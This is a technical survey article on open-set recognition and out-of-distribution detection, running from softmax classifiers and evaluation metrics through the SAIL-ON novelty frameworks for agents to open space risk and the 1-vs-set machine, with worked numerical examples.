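# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection in agents that must handle novelty

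## Familiar and unfamiliar inputs: the basic ideas

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are closely related problems in machine learning. Both concern a trained system that encounters a kind of input absent from its training examples. The aim is to flag such an input instead of processing it as a familiar case, so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it detects an object that was not in its training.

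Much of the research uses image classifiers, which assign each image to one class from a fixed list. If a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given a picture of an airplane, it must answer "cat" or "dog", because those are its only possible outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and adds that the classifier may give its wrong answer with high confidence. This happens if the airplane shares some of the visual traits that separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

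### Why the classifier answers anyway

The failure follows from the closed-world assumption that every input the system receives in use will come from the same source as its training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, explains that for a cat-dog classifier this amounts to assuming that no other classes exist. As *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes, the classifier therefore returns whichever known class is most likely, so it always gives an unknown object a known label.

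The training distribution is the source of the training data. It covers more than the list of classes. For example, the animals in a training set of cats and dogs have particular breeds and poses and appear against particular backgrounds. An input from the same source is in-distribution, or familiar, and an input from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). In practice, nobody can write the training distribution down. Developers have only a finite sample from it, which leaves some things out. Valdenegro-Toro counts even a dog as OOD if its breed is missing from the sample.

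Inside a neural network, the classification happens in stages. Most of the network converts the image into a list of numbers, its features, which training has shaped to help separate the known classes. A final layer combines the features into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

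Suppose the airplane image receives a logit of 1.2 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The exponentials are about 3.32 and 1.22, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.73 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog". These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for any image, so none is left for "neither". At best, 0.73 is the probability that the image shows a cat given that it shows a cat or a dog, and an airplane image doesn't meet that condition. Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, so 11.2 and 10.2 would have produced the same probabilities.

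### Four names for overlapping tasks

Researchers have worked on this problem under several names, often with little contact between groups. Yang and colleagues distinguish the tasks using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9.

*Anomaly detection* starts from a single notion of what is normal and looks for departures from it. With the MNIST handwritten digits, for example, a detector might train only on images of 3s and then have to pick out the other nine digits. In another version of the task, such as factory inspection, the objects are of the right kind and the detector looks for surface defects. *Novelty detection* looks for new classes. A detector that has learned from the digits 0 to 5 must recognize that a 7 is new, but it need not tell a 2 from a 4. People often use the two terms interchangeably, though "anomaly" usually suggests a fault or a fraud, while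 "novelty" suggests something worth learning from.

*Open-set recognition* uses the same split of the digits, but the system must also label the 2 and the 4 correctly as well as reject the 7. *OOD detection* largely shares that goal, but its tests usually treat a whole dataset as familiar and draw the unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. All ten digits would then be familiar, and the OOD inputs might be pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

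An anomaly is not necessarily OOD, as Li and colleagues note, because a rare input can still come from the training distribution. For example, a hairless cat is unusual in a training set with ten thousand furry ones, but it still belongs to that set. Similarly, a classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is low is not necessarily doing open-set recognition. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that such a classifier still works under the closed-world assumption. It declines because it cannot choose between known classes, not because it has detected that the input belongs to none of them.

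Researchers disagree about how much open-set recognition and OOD detection differ. Yang and colleagues hold that both deal with the appearance of new classes and differ mainly in their benchmarks. They add that open-set recognition discourages extra training data and that OOD detection extends beyond ordinary classification. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) instead assigns new classes to open-set recognition and changes of appearance to OOD detection. A survey from the same year, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), maintains that the main difference was the benchmark setup. That view fits the way most researchers use the terms, but the distinction between new classes and changes of appearance matters more than the names.

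### New classes and new appearances

Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training, as when a model trained without airplanes receives a picture of one. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves their correct labels unchanged. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs that then receives drawings of dogs. If $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for the labels, covariate shift changes only the distribution $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes both $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$.

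A detector should clearly flag semantic shift, since no available label is correct. Covariate shift is harder to judge. A blurry dog is still a dog, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count it as familiar in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, and want the classifier to label it. They also found that every method they tested had serious trouble flagging new classes while accepting familiar ones despite changes in style or image quality. In other settings, it is better to flag covariate shift. Yang and colleagues give the examples of medical images and of game-playing programs built for only one environment, which should refuse to act as soon as the environment differs from the one they trained in. A detector should therefore flag covariate shift when the system behind it cannot cope with the change.

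OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble familiar ones. To the cat-dog classifier, a wolf is near OOD and a handwritten digit is far OOD. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two by type of shift in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the same benchmark. Near-OOD datasets differ from the familiar data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also look obviously different.

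### From a score to a decision

Detectors vary a great deal in what they compute, but nearly all of them give each input $x$ a novelty score $S(x)$ and flag the input as OOD if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold that someone has to choose. (Some papers reverse the direction, so that low scores mean novelty.) One simple novelty score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. This score is 0.27 for the airplane above, and with only two classes it can never exceed 0.5.

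The table applies this score to ten images, with invented values and a threshold of 0.20.

| Image | Source | Novelty score | Decision at 0.20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera | Familiar | 0.01 | Accept | Correct |
| Dog on a lawn | Familiar | 0.02 | Accept | Correct |
| Sleeping cat | Familiar | 0.05 | Accept | Correct |
| Wolf | OOD | 0.06 | Accept | Miss |
| Running dog | Familiar | 0.08 | Accept | Correct |
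| Fox | OOD | 0.15 | Accept | Miss |
| Dog half hidden by a chair | Familiar | 0.27 | Flag | False alarm |
| Airplane | OOD | 0.27 | Flag | Correct |
| House | OOD | 0.36 | Flag | Correct |
| Handwritten digit | OOD | 0.44 | Flag | Correct |

The detector misses two of the five OOD images, a miss rate of 40%, and raises a false alarm on one of the five familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.30 removes the false alarm but also misses the airplane, which raises the miss rate to 60%. Catching the wolf would require lowering the threshold to 0.06, which would add a false alarm on the running dog. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe this trade-off between the two kinds of error as a general property of such detectors. A better score can lower one error rate without raising the other, whereas the threshold only sets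 the balance between them.

Researchers therefore usually evaluate the score with a measure that does not depend on any one threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The wolf outscores three familiar images and the fox outscores four. The airplane outscores four and ties with the half-hidden dog, which makes 4.5, and the house and the digit each outscore all five. The total is 21.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.86.

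A second common measure, FPR@95, uses a fixed threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. A lower FPR@95 is better. With only five familiar images, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold has to be just above 0.27. The wolf, the fox and the airplane then pass as familiar, and FPR@95 is 60%.

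FPR stands for "false positive rate". This definition treats familiar inputs as the positives, so a false positive is a missed novelty, an OOD input that passed as familiar, although most people would take the term to mean a false alarm. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the measure in this sense. Other papers treat OOD inputs as the positives, set the threshold to catch 95% of them, and report how many familiar inputs are also flagged. On the ten images above, that convention gives 40% instead of 60%. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers which cite one another switch between the two conventions without saying so. The OpenOOD benchmark also switched conventions. Yang and colleagues treated familiar inputs as positives in the first version,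 and Zhang and colleagues treated OOD inputs as positives in the next. An FPR@95 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which convention produced it. AUROC is the same under both, because they compare the same pairs.

AUROC has weaknesses of its own. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, using the spread of the predicted probabilities as the novelty score. Although the AUROC was 0.97, some clothing pictures received very low scores, and no threshold separated the two sets completely. AUROC also does not reflect how rare novel inputs are. If ten inputs in ten thousand are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, the detector raises about 500 false alarms and at most ten genuine ones.

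Benchmark results mostly support the idea that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a method built on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. With CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the familiar data, the method's AUROC was 1.00 against handwritten digits but 0.92 against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with the simple softmax score, which reached 0.91 for far OOD and 0.88 for near. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, however, near OOD was slightly easier to detect (0.80 against 0.78), so how similar images look to people only roughly predicts what a given score will detect. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, the score reached 0.85 for far OOD and 0.76 for near,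 but Zhang and colleagues had sorted those datasets into near and far by how hard they were to detect, so some gap was inevitable.

### From single images to agents

An agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, receives a stream of inputs and takes actions that affect what it meets next, so it also matters whether an alarm comes in time to be useful. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, measures this alongside AUROC. The main body of evidence on such agents comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents to cope with changes that separate evaluation teams kept hidden from them (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). In SAIL-ON's results,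 a "false positive" is a report of novelty before any has occurred, whereas in the version of FPR@95 that treats familiar inputs as the positives, it is a missed novelty.

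## What counts as novel

For an image classifier, an input is unfamiliar if it comes from a different source than the training data. That definition is too narrow for an agent, because a rule of its environment can change while every observation still looks ordinary, and its sensors never detect some changes. Some researchers therefore define novelty by what happened to the environment, and others by what the agent knows. This choice determines which alarms count as correct.

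### Changes to the environment

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes the problem as coping with sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance. He assumes the changes are fairly stable, so the agent has to learn something lasting rather than just wait for a disturbance to pass. His example is an underwater vehicle for coastal waters that strays into a new region, where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent wear down its batteries. Langley says a theory of novelty should describe the transformations that turn one environment into another. These can change space itself (a flat world becomes a sphere), the kinds of objects in it, the processes that act on those objects, or the constraints on what can happen, which include natural laws and other agents' goals.

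*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) also uses permanence to distinguish novelties from anomalies, which it treats as one-time events. On this view, wind is a novelty if it persists but an anomaly if it is a single gust.

A working group in the SAIL-ON program sorted environmental changes into types and called the result the novelty hierarchy. The program started in 2019 with nine types, according to Langley, and finished with eight. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess. The last column of the table is for a detector that scores one board position at a time and has no memory of earlier ones.

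| Group | What is new | Chess example | Visible in one position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | The board has extra columns | Yes |
| Single entities | Agents | The opponent adopts an unfamiliar opening | Possibly, if it leads to unfamiliar positions |
| Single entities | Actions | The opponent thinks longer before each move | No |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Rooks and bishops start on each other's squares | Yes |
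| Multiple entities | Interactions | Taking an opposing piece also costs the agent one of its own | No |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Every third turn, all pieces shift forward by a square | Probably |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | Winning requires capturing one piece of every type | No |
| Complex phenomena | Events | Captured pieces come back after a while | Rarely |

Half of these changes produce positions that look ordinary. For example, to detect that the agent lost one of its own pieces by making a capture, a system must compare the board after the move with the board that a model of the game predicts.

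Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, note that a higher level in the hierarchy need not be harder to detect or adapt to. Some novelties fit several levels, and they assigned these to the best fit. Their version also had "rules" where the final one has "environment". Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, report that the informal definitions were ambiguous enough for different groups to generate novelties by different standards. They therefore wrote a formal test for each type. For example, a new object must be more than another instance of a familiar type, and it must affect how the environment works or scores performance. A new property qualifies if some action or event depends on it.

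### World, observation and agent

A list of environmental changes doesn't show whether the agent could perceive them. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, address this by separating the state of the world, the observation that reaches the agent, and the agent's internal state. A "perceptual operator" $\mathcal{P}$ represents the sensors and any processing outside the agent. It turns a world state $w$ into an observation $x = \mathcal{P}(w)$, usually losing some information. The agent then updates its internal state and acts.

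One example is CartPole, a standard control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The world state includes gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the force of each push. The agent receives only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

Novelty, in this framework, is dissimilarity from everything that came before. Let $E$ be the record of all world states so far. An outside observer keeps this record, so it does not depend on what the agent remembers. A new world state $w'$ is a world novelty if

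$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$$

Here the dissimilarity function $D_w$ measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and $\delta_w$ is a threshold. Because of the minimum, a new state counts as novel only if it differs enough from even the most similar past state. Observation novelty has the same form, but its function $D_o$ compares the states as they appear through the sensors, and its threshold is $\delta_o$.

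Boult and colleagues did not define a dissimilarity function for the agent's internal state. Instead, an agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any state it knows, or when it enters a special state reserved for novel inputs. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) later added a dissimilarity function and threshold for the agent, which the agent can compute itself. Computing world dissimilarity, however, requires access to the true state of the world, which evaluators have when they run a simulator but nobody has in the real world.

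A great deal depends on the choice of dissimilarity function. Plain distance between two CartPole states would change with the units of measurement, and it would make a new starting angle look like a new world. Boult and colleagues instead take an agent that acts optimally in the familiar world $w$, run it in the changed world $w'$, and measure how far the two worlds diverge at each step:

$$D_o(w, w') = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(x_{\text{next}}^{w} - x_{\text{next}}^{w'}\right)^2\right]$$

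Both terms start from the same observation and action and differ only in which world's physics produces the next observation. The result is the agent's average squared prediction error, which is zero for two states of the same world.

Something can be new to the world, to the observations or to the agent without being new to all three, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) applies their framework to classifiers that label human activities in video, and most of the examples below come from that paper.

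| World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent reports novelty | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | The classifier marks its first video of someone blow-drying hair as a new activity |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | It takes hair ironing for hair brushing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | It guesses, correctly, that something new happened off camera |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | Something new happens off camera, and it reports nothing |
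| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | A sensor error shifts the colors, and it raises an alarm |
| No | Yes | No | Faux and ignored | The colors shift, and it labels the activity as usual |
| No | No | Yes | Faux | It reports a new activity when someone walks three dogs on a leash |

### Harm and nuisance

None of these names indicates whether a novelty does any damage. For that, Boult and colleagues use regret, the loss $\ell$ that follows from the agent's action $a$ minus the loss that would have followed from the best action $a^*$:

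$$R(x, a) = \ell(x, a) - \ell(x, a^*)$$

In CartPole, the loss at each step is 1 if the cart or pole goes out of bounds and 0 otherwise. Over a reasonable range, changes to gravity or to the force of a push did not affect the performance of an agent that was optimal in the original world, even though it was now predicting with the wrong physics. A steady sideways force did hurt performance, and stronger forces hurt it more. Once the sideways force exceeded the force of the agent's own push, no policy could keep the pole up. A novelty that causes little or no regret, such as the changed push, is called "managed".

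Nuisance novelty has a narrower meaning in this framework than the name suggests. World regret takes account of everything in the world, while observation regret judges the agent only on what its sensors deliver. A novelty is a nuisance if the two significantly disagree. Suppose there is a second cart and pole that the agent cannot see and that never touches the first. If the hidden pole changes, the agent's performance does not suffer, so the novelty is managed. But if the evaluators also penalize the agent for not reporting the change, world regret goes up while observation regret stays the same, and the change becomes a nuisance. The difference lies entirely in the scoring. (For CartPole3D, a three-dimensional version of the task, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test.)

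Most authors use the term more loosely, for a real change that does not matter to the agent's task. Prijatelj and colleagues give the example of a person dancing in a shirt of a color the classifier has never seen. The activity is still dancing, so reporting a new activity would be wrong. However, a change that should not matter can still worsen a classifier's performance. When Prijatelj and colleagues altered familiar videos in ways absent from training, the two classifiers they tested did worse, especially on rotated videos and inverted colors, although the activities had not changed.

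### What the agent can derive

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, start from the agent instead. They observe that a mass spectrometer may be novel to a diabetes patient and routine to the doctor who uses it, so novelty cannot be a property of the object alone. Their definition is that something is novel to an agent if the agent has no way to derive it from what it knows. If $\mathcal{K}$ is the agent's knowledge, including whatever its neural networks have learned, and $\nu$ represents some aspect of the environment, then $\nu$ is a novelty when

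$$\mathcal{K} \nvdash \nu$$

where the crossed-out symbol means "does not allow the agent to derive".

The agent in their experiments plans its way through a Minecraft-like world in which it has to craft a pogo stick. Suppose a new character, a supplier, turns up. Goel and colleagues distinguish four kinds of novelty by their effect on the agent's plans:

- A *prohibitive* novelty rules out every plan that the agent can derive from its present knowledge, but knowledge of the novelty would make a successful plan possible. This would be the case if an essential ingredient were now available only from the supplier.
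- An *obstructive* novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail when the agent tries to carry it out, as when a tree no longer breaks into logs. The task suffers only if the plan relies on that action.
- A *beneficial* novelty allows a shorter or cheaper plan than any the agent had before. The supplier might hand over materials that the agent would otherwise have to collect.
- A *nuisance* novelty offers no such gain. For every successful plan that draws on knowledge of it, the agent already had one at least as short.

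The kinds can overlap. If a novelty makes an action fail that the agent's shortest plan never uses, it is obstructive by definition and may also be a nuisance. The same change can also belong to different kinds for different agents. *OpenMIND*, a set of slides by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues (2021) on their SAIL-ON agent, describes a novelty that adds axes to a game of this sort. An axe reduces the effort of turning trees into logs, but making one from scratch takes more effort than it can save in a single game. The novelty is therefore beneficial to an agent that already has an axe and a nuisance to one that has only the recipe.

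Goel and colleagues' definition of novelty has no threshold, so very small differences can count. Chadwick and colleagues imagine an agent that encounters a missile with a range of 51 km when its model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km. If the agent cannot derive slight variations itself, the missile is technically novel, though the difference would probably not affect the mission. Goel and colleagues accept that an agent could find endless such novelties, and their agent deals with a novelty only when its task requires it.

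Molineaux and colleagues object instead that if novelty depends on what an agent has experienced, two agents with different histories can never face the same novelty, so nobody can fairly compare how they handle it. They define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. This definition is better for a benchmark because evaluators can make one change to the environment and test every agent on it. It is less useful to an agent in operation, which has only its own knowledge and observations.

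SAIL-ON drew on both views. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, the program defined novelties as situations that violate assumptions in an agent's model of the world, but the program's hierarchy classifies changes to the environment. In *Open Issues in Open World Learning* (2024), a set of slides on the program's lessons, Scheirer lists as an open question whether a single theory can reconcile the two views, and asks whether the hierarchy has any theoretical basis.

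The framework of Boult and colleagues comes closest to combining them, since it records both the world and the agent's response. It leaves the dissimilarity functions and thresholds to whoever applies it, so it is more a language for stating definitions than a definition. Boult and colleagues defend this openness by arguing that any theory that generates novelties from a fixed stock of worlds and transformations must be incomplete, because the stock is itself a closed world. This is a fair point against treating Langley's transformations as exhaustive, but an evaluator still needs some way to produce test cases.

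### Hard cases

Boult, Windesheim and colleagues use a change of cart color in CartPole, say from green to red, as an example of something that an agent receiving only positions and velocities can never detect. The change is an imperceptible world novelty if the evaluators' dissimilarity function takes color into account, and a nuisance if they also score detection. It is not a novelty under Langley's definition, because performance does not suffer, and it fails Molineaux and colleagues' test because nothing in the environment depends on color. Goel and colleagues' agent could not represent it either, and they regard an agent's means of representation as a hard limit on the novelties it can capture. An OOD score on the inputs would not change, because the inputs are the same as before. If the agent used a camera, the score might well rise, and a controller that had only ever seen green carts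 might fail, which would satisfy Langley's definition. Molineaux and colleagues' test would still exclude the change.

A rare event that was in the training data raises the opposite problem. Suppose one gust of wind hit the cart during a million steps of training, and an identical gust hits it now. The minimum in Boult and colleagues' formula is zero because the record already contains a matching state, so the gust is not novel, however rare. If gusts became frequent, that could be a novelty, since the framework allows for changes in how often things happen. For Goel and colleagues, whether the gust is novel depends on whether the agent retained anything from the first one. Prijatelj and colleagues similarly note that a forgotten state will seem new again to a system with limited memory. Langley would not count a single gust as novel, since it doesn't last. An OOD score may well still flag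 it, because many scores rise for any input that was scarce in training. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) separates outliers and anomalies from novelty but notes that all of them can cause surprise, so a detector cannot tell them apart by measuring surprise alone.

Familiar objects can also appear in an unfamiliar combination. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) distinguishes absolute novelty, which is something the agent has never seen, from contextual novelty, which is an unexpected event. The swapped rooks and bishops are a contextual novelty, and in the hierarchy they are a new relation. Under Boult and colleagues' framework, the swap is novel if the dissimilarity function compares whole boards, but not if it compares pieces one by one. An OOD score also depends on this choice, since a detector that examined each piece separately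 would find 32 familiar pieces. Goel and colleagues would count the arrangement as novel if the agent could not derive it, but they also describe new arrangements of trees as useless novelties that an agent should not spend time discovering.

The last case is a fault in the simulator. Musliner and colleagues list "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among the lessons from their agent's evaluations. A bug that makes a lasting change to the physics can be a novelty under all of these definitions, since none requires the change to be intentional. If the bug only garbles the signal from an unchanged scene, Boult and colleagues would call it a faux novelty. But Langley's transformations include changes to how agents perceive things, so a lasting fault of this kind could qualify if it hurt performance. An OOD score could easily detect a garbled signal, but it could not show whether the world or the sensor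 had changed. In SAIL-ON, reporting a real bug before the evaluators had introduced their novelty would have counted as a false alarm.

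## Open space risk and classifiers that can answer "unknown"

A classifier can reject inputs from a new class only if it limits how far each known class extends. Ordinary classifiers set no such limit, and the first formal theory of open-set recognition was an attempt to supply one.

### A boundary on one side only

A linear classifier can decide whether an image shows a dog. It treats the image's features as a point $x$ in a space with one dimension per feature and computes the score $w \cdot x + b$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the bias $b$. The points with a score of zero form a plane, and the classifier labels every point on the positive side "dog". A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for choosing the plane, places it to leave the widest possible gap between the training dogs and non-dogs. The plane is the only boundary of the dog side, so a point on that side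 gets the label "dog" even if it is a thousand times farther from the plane than any training dog.

An SVM trained to separate dogs from non-dogs can classify a raccoon as a dog with high confidence. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that an SVM's confidence increases with distance from the plane separating the two classes, so declining to answer when confidence is low rejects only the inputs near that plane. Training on more non-dogs may not help either. If the non-dogs are frogs and birds, the SVM finds a plane between them and the dogs, and a raccoon that lies beyond the dogs ends up on the dog side.

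### Measuring the risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) introduced a measure of this problem called open space risk. Open space, $\mathcal{O}$, is the region far from the training data. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) later defined it as everything outside balls of a fixed radius around the known training examples. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both the class's training examples and the open space. Then

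$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Open space risk is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues reason that far from the data there is no reason to prefer one label to another, so all parts of open space should count equally. The outer ball keeps the space finite, because a probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite space.

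The classifier should then minimize this risk together with its error on the training data, $R_{\varepsilon}$:

$$\arg\min_{f} \left\{ R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\varepsilon}(f) \right\}$$

The constant $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of the training error. If $f$ could take any shape, a classifier could bring both terms of the objective to zero by accepting only a tiny region around each training dog, but it would reject nearly every new dog. The result therefore depends heavily on which shapes $f$ may take.

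### A half-plane, a slab and a disc

Suppose there are two features, and the training examples of a class fill a disc of radius 1. Open space is the region outside that disc but inside a larger disc of radius $R$. Three classifiers accept all the training examples. The first accepts a half-plane that contains the disc and whose edge touches it, the second accepts the slab between two parallel lines that touch the disc on opposite sides, and the third accepts only the disc.

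| Accepted region | Open space risk, $R = 10$ | Open space risk, $R = 100$ | Share of outer disc accepted, $R = 10$ | Share of outer disc accepted, $R = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Slab | 0.92 | 0.992 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Disc | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

For example, the slab covers an area of about 39.9 within the outer disc of radius 10. The training disc covers 3.14 of that area, so the risk is 1 − 3.14/39.9 = 0.92.

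Under the formula, the slab's risk is only slightly lower than the half-plane's, and it also approaches 1 as the outer disc grows. Scheirer and colleagues nevertheless put a slab's risk at zero, because they compare the slab with the whole outer ball, as in the last two columns. The formula instead compares accepted open space with everything accepted. The slab accepts far less space than the half-plane, but it still extends infinitely in two directions.

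The disc's risk does not depend on $R$, but it can be above zero. A disc of radius 1.5, which leaves some room for new members of the class, has a risk of 0.56 because more than half of its area lies outside the training disc.

### The 1-vs-set machine

Scheirer and colleagues turned the slab into a working classifier, the 1-vs-set machine. Its name refers to telling one class apart from the set of other known classes. It works as follows:

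1. Train a linear SVM to separate the class from examples of other known classes. (A variant trains on the class alone.)
2. Compute the SVM's score for every training example and sort the scores.
3. Take the SVM's own plane as the near plane, and add a parallel far plane through the highest-scoring member of the class.
4. Move the planes from one training score to the next, in whichever direction reduces the combined risk.
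5. Shift each plane off the example it has reached, by an amount that depends on settings chosen by the user.
6. Accept a new input only if its score falls between the two planes.

Because the ratio of integrals can be intractable to compute, step 4 uses a substitute. If the planes are at scores $\delta_A$ and $\delta_\Omega$, and $\delta^+$ is the separation needed to contain all the training members of the class, the main part of the slab's risk is

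$$\frac{\delta_\Omega - \delta_A}{\delta^+} + \frac{\delta^+}{\delta_\Omega - \delta_A}$$

The first term penalizes a slab that is too wide, and the second penalizes one that is too narrow. Their sum is lowest, at 2, when the slab is as wide as the data, and rises to 2.5 when the slab is twice or half as wide. Two more terms cover the space just around each plane. The training error can shift the planes so that the slab is wider or narrower than the data.

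Suppose the training dogs have scores from 1 to 3 and a raccoon has a score of 9. The SVM alone would label the raccoon a dog, with higher confidence than for any of the training dogs. A slab that accepts only scores from 1 to 3 would reject it. To handle several classes, a developer trains one machine per class, and the system answers "unknown" when none of them accepts the input.

### Openness

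To test the machine, Scheirer and colleagues needed to express how many unknown classes a test contains. They defined

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

where the target classes are those that the system has to identify. In one experiment, the system learned to verify the faces of 12 people. If the test includes only those 12, openness is $1 - \sqrt{24/24} = 0$. With 82 impostors, the test has 94 people, and openness is $1 - \sqrt{24/106} = 0.52$, or 52%. At zero openness, the 1-vs-set machine and an ordinary linear SVM performed about equally well. A large gap opened between them as impostors joined the test.

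The object-recognition experiments used 88 classes and drew the unknown images from a different photograph collection than the training images. Openness ranged from 42% to 82%. Every classifier got worse as openness increased, but at 82% the 1-vs-set machine wrongly accepted 8,129 fewer images than the linear SVM over the whole series of tests. Scheirer and colleagues scored these tests by the F-measure, which combines the share of the class that the system finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. Accuracy would have been misleading, because a classifier that finds only 1 of 100 dogs and correctly rejects 100,000 other images is 99.9% accurate but has an F-measure of 0.02.

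Geng and colleagues point out that the openness formula can give a negative result, such as −0.05 for 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11 here and leaves the face example unchanged. Neither version accounts for how similar the classes are, so adding 82 trucks to the face test would give the same openness as adding 82 strangers, although trucks should be much easier to reject.

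### Membership that falls with distance

The slab's remaining weakness is that the space it gives each class is still unbounded, as Geng and colleagues and Mahdavi and Carvalho both note. Curved boundaries can enclose a class completely, but a classifier that can draw them will not necessarily do so. A common choice is an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the linear score with

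$$\sum_i y_i \alpha_i e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2} + b$$

Each training example $x_i$ contributes a bump that is positive if the example belongs to the class ($y_i = 1$) and negative if it does not ($y_i = -1$). Training sets the heights $\alpha_i$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the bumps fall off. With $\gamma = 1$, a bump shrinks to about 0.0001 of its height at a distance of 3. Far from all the examples, only $b$ remains. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, use this to prove that the accepted region is bounded if and only if $b$ is negative. If $b$ is positive, the classifier accepts everything far enough away. Ordinary training can produce either sign, so their method adds a term to the training objective that can force $b$ below zero.

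*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) gives a more general condition, called compact abating probability, which requires the probability of class membership to decrease ("abate") as a point moves away from the known data into open space. Suppose the probability is never more than $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest training example of the class, and the classifier accepts an input only if the probability is at least 0.1. Since $e^{-2.3}$ is about 0.1, the classifier accepts only inputs within about 2.3 units of a training example. The accepted region then fits inside a finite number of balls, so it is bounded. If open space begins one unit from the training examples, raising the threshold to 0.37 ($e^{-1}$) eliminates the open space risk.

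Bendale and Boult extended this guarantee to weighted sums of such functions, provided no weight is negative. Every level of open space risk, including zero, has a threshold that achieves it. They add that a classifier with the zero-risk threshold may generalize poorly or not at all. In the example, a threshold of 0.37 would reject every new dog more than one unit from a training dog.

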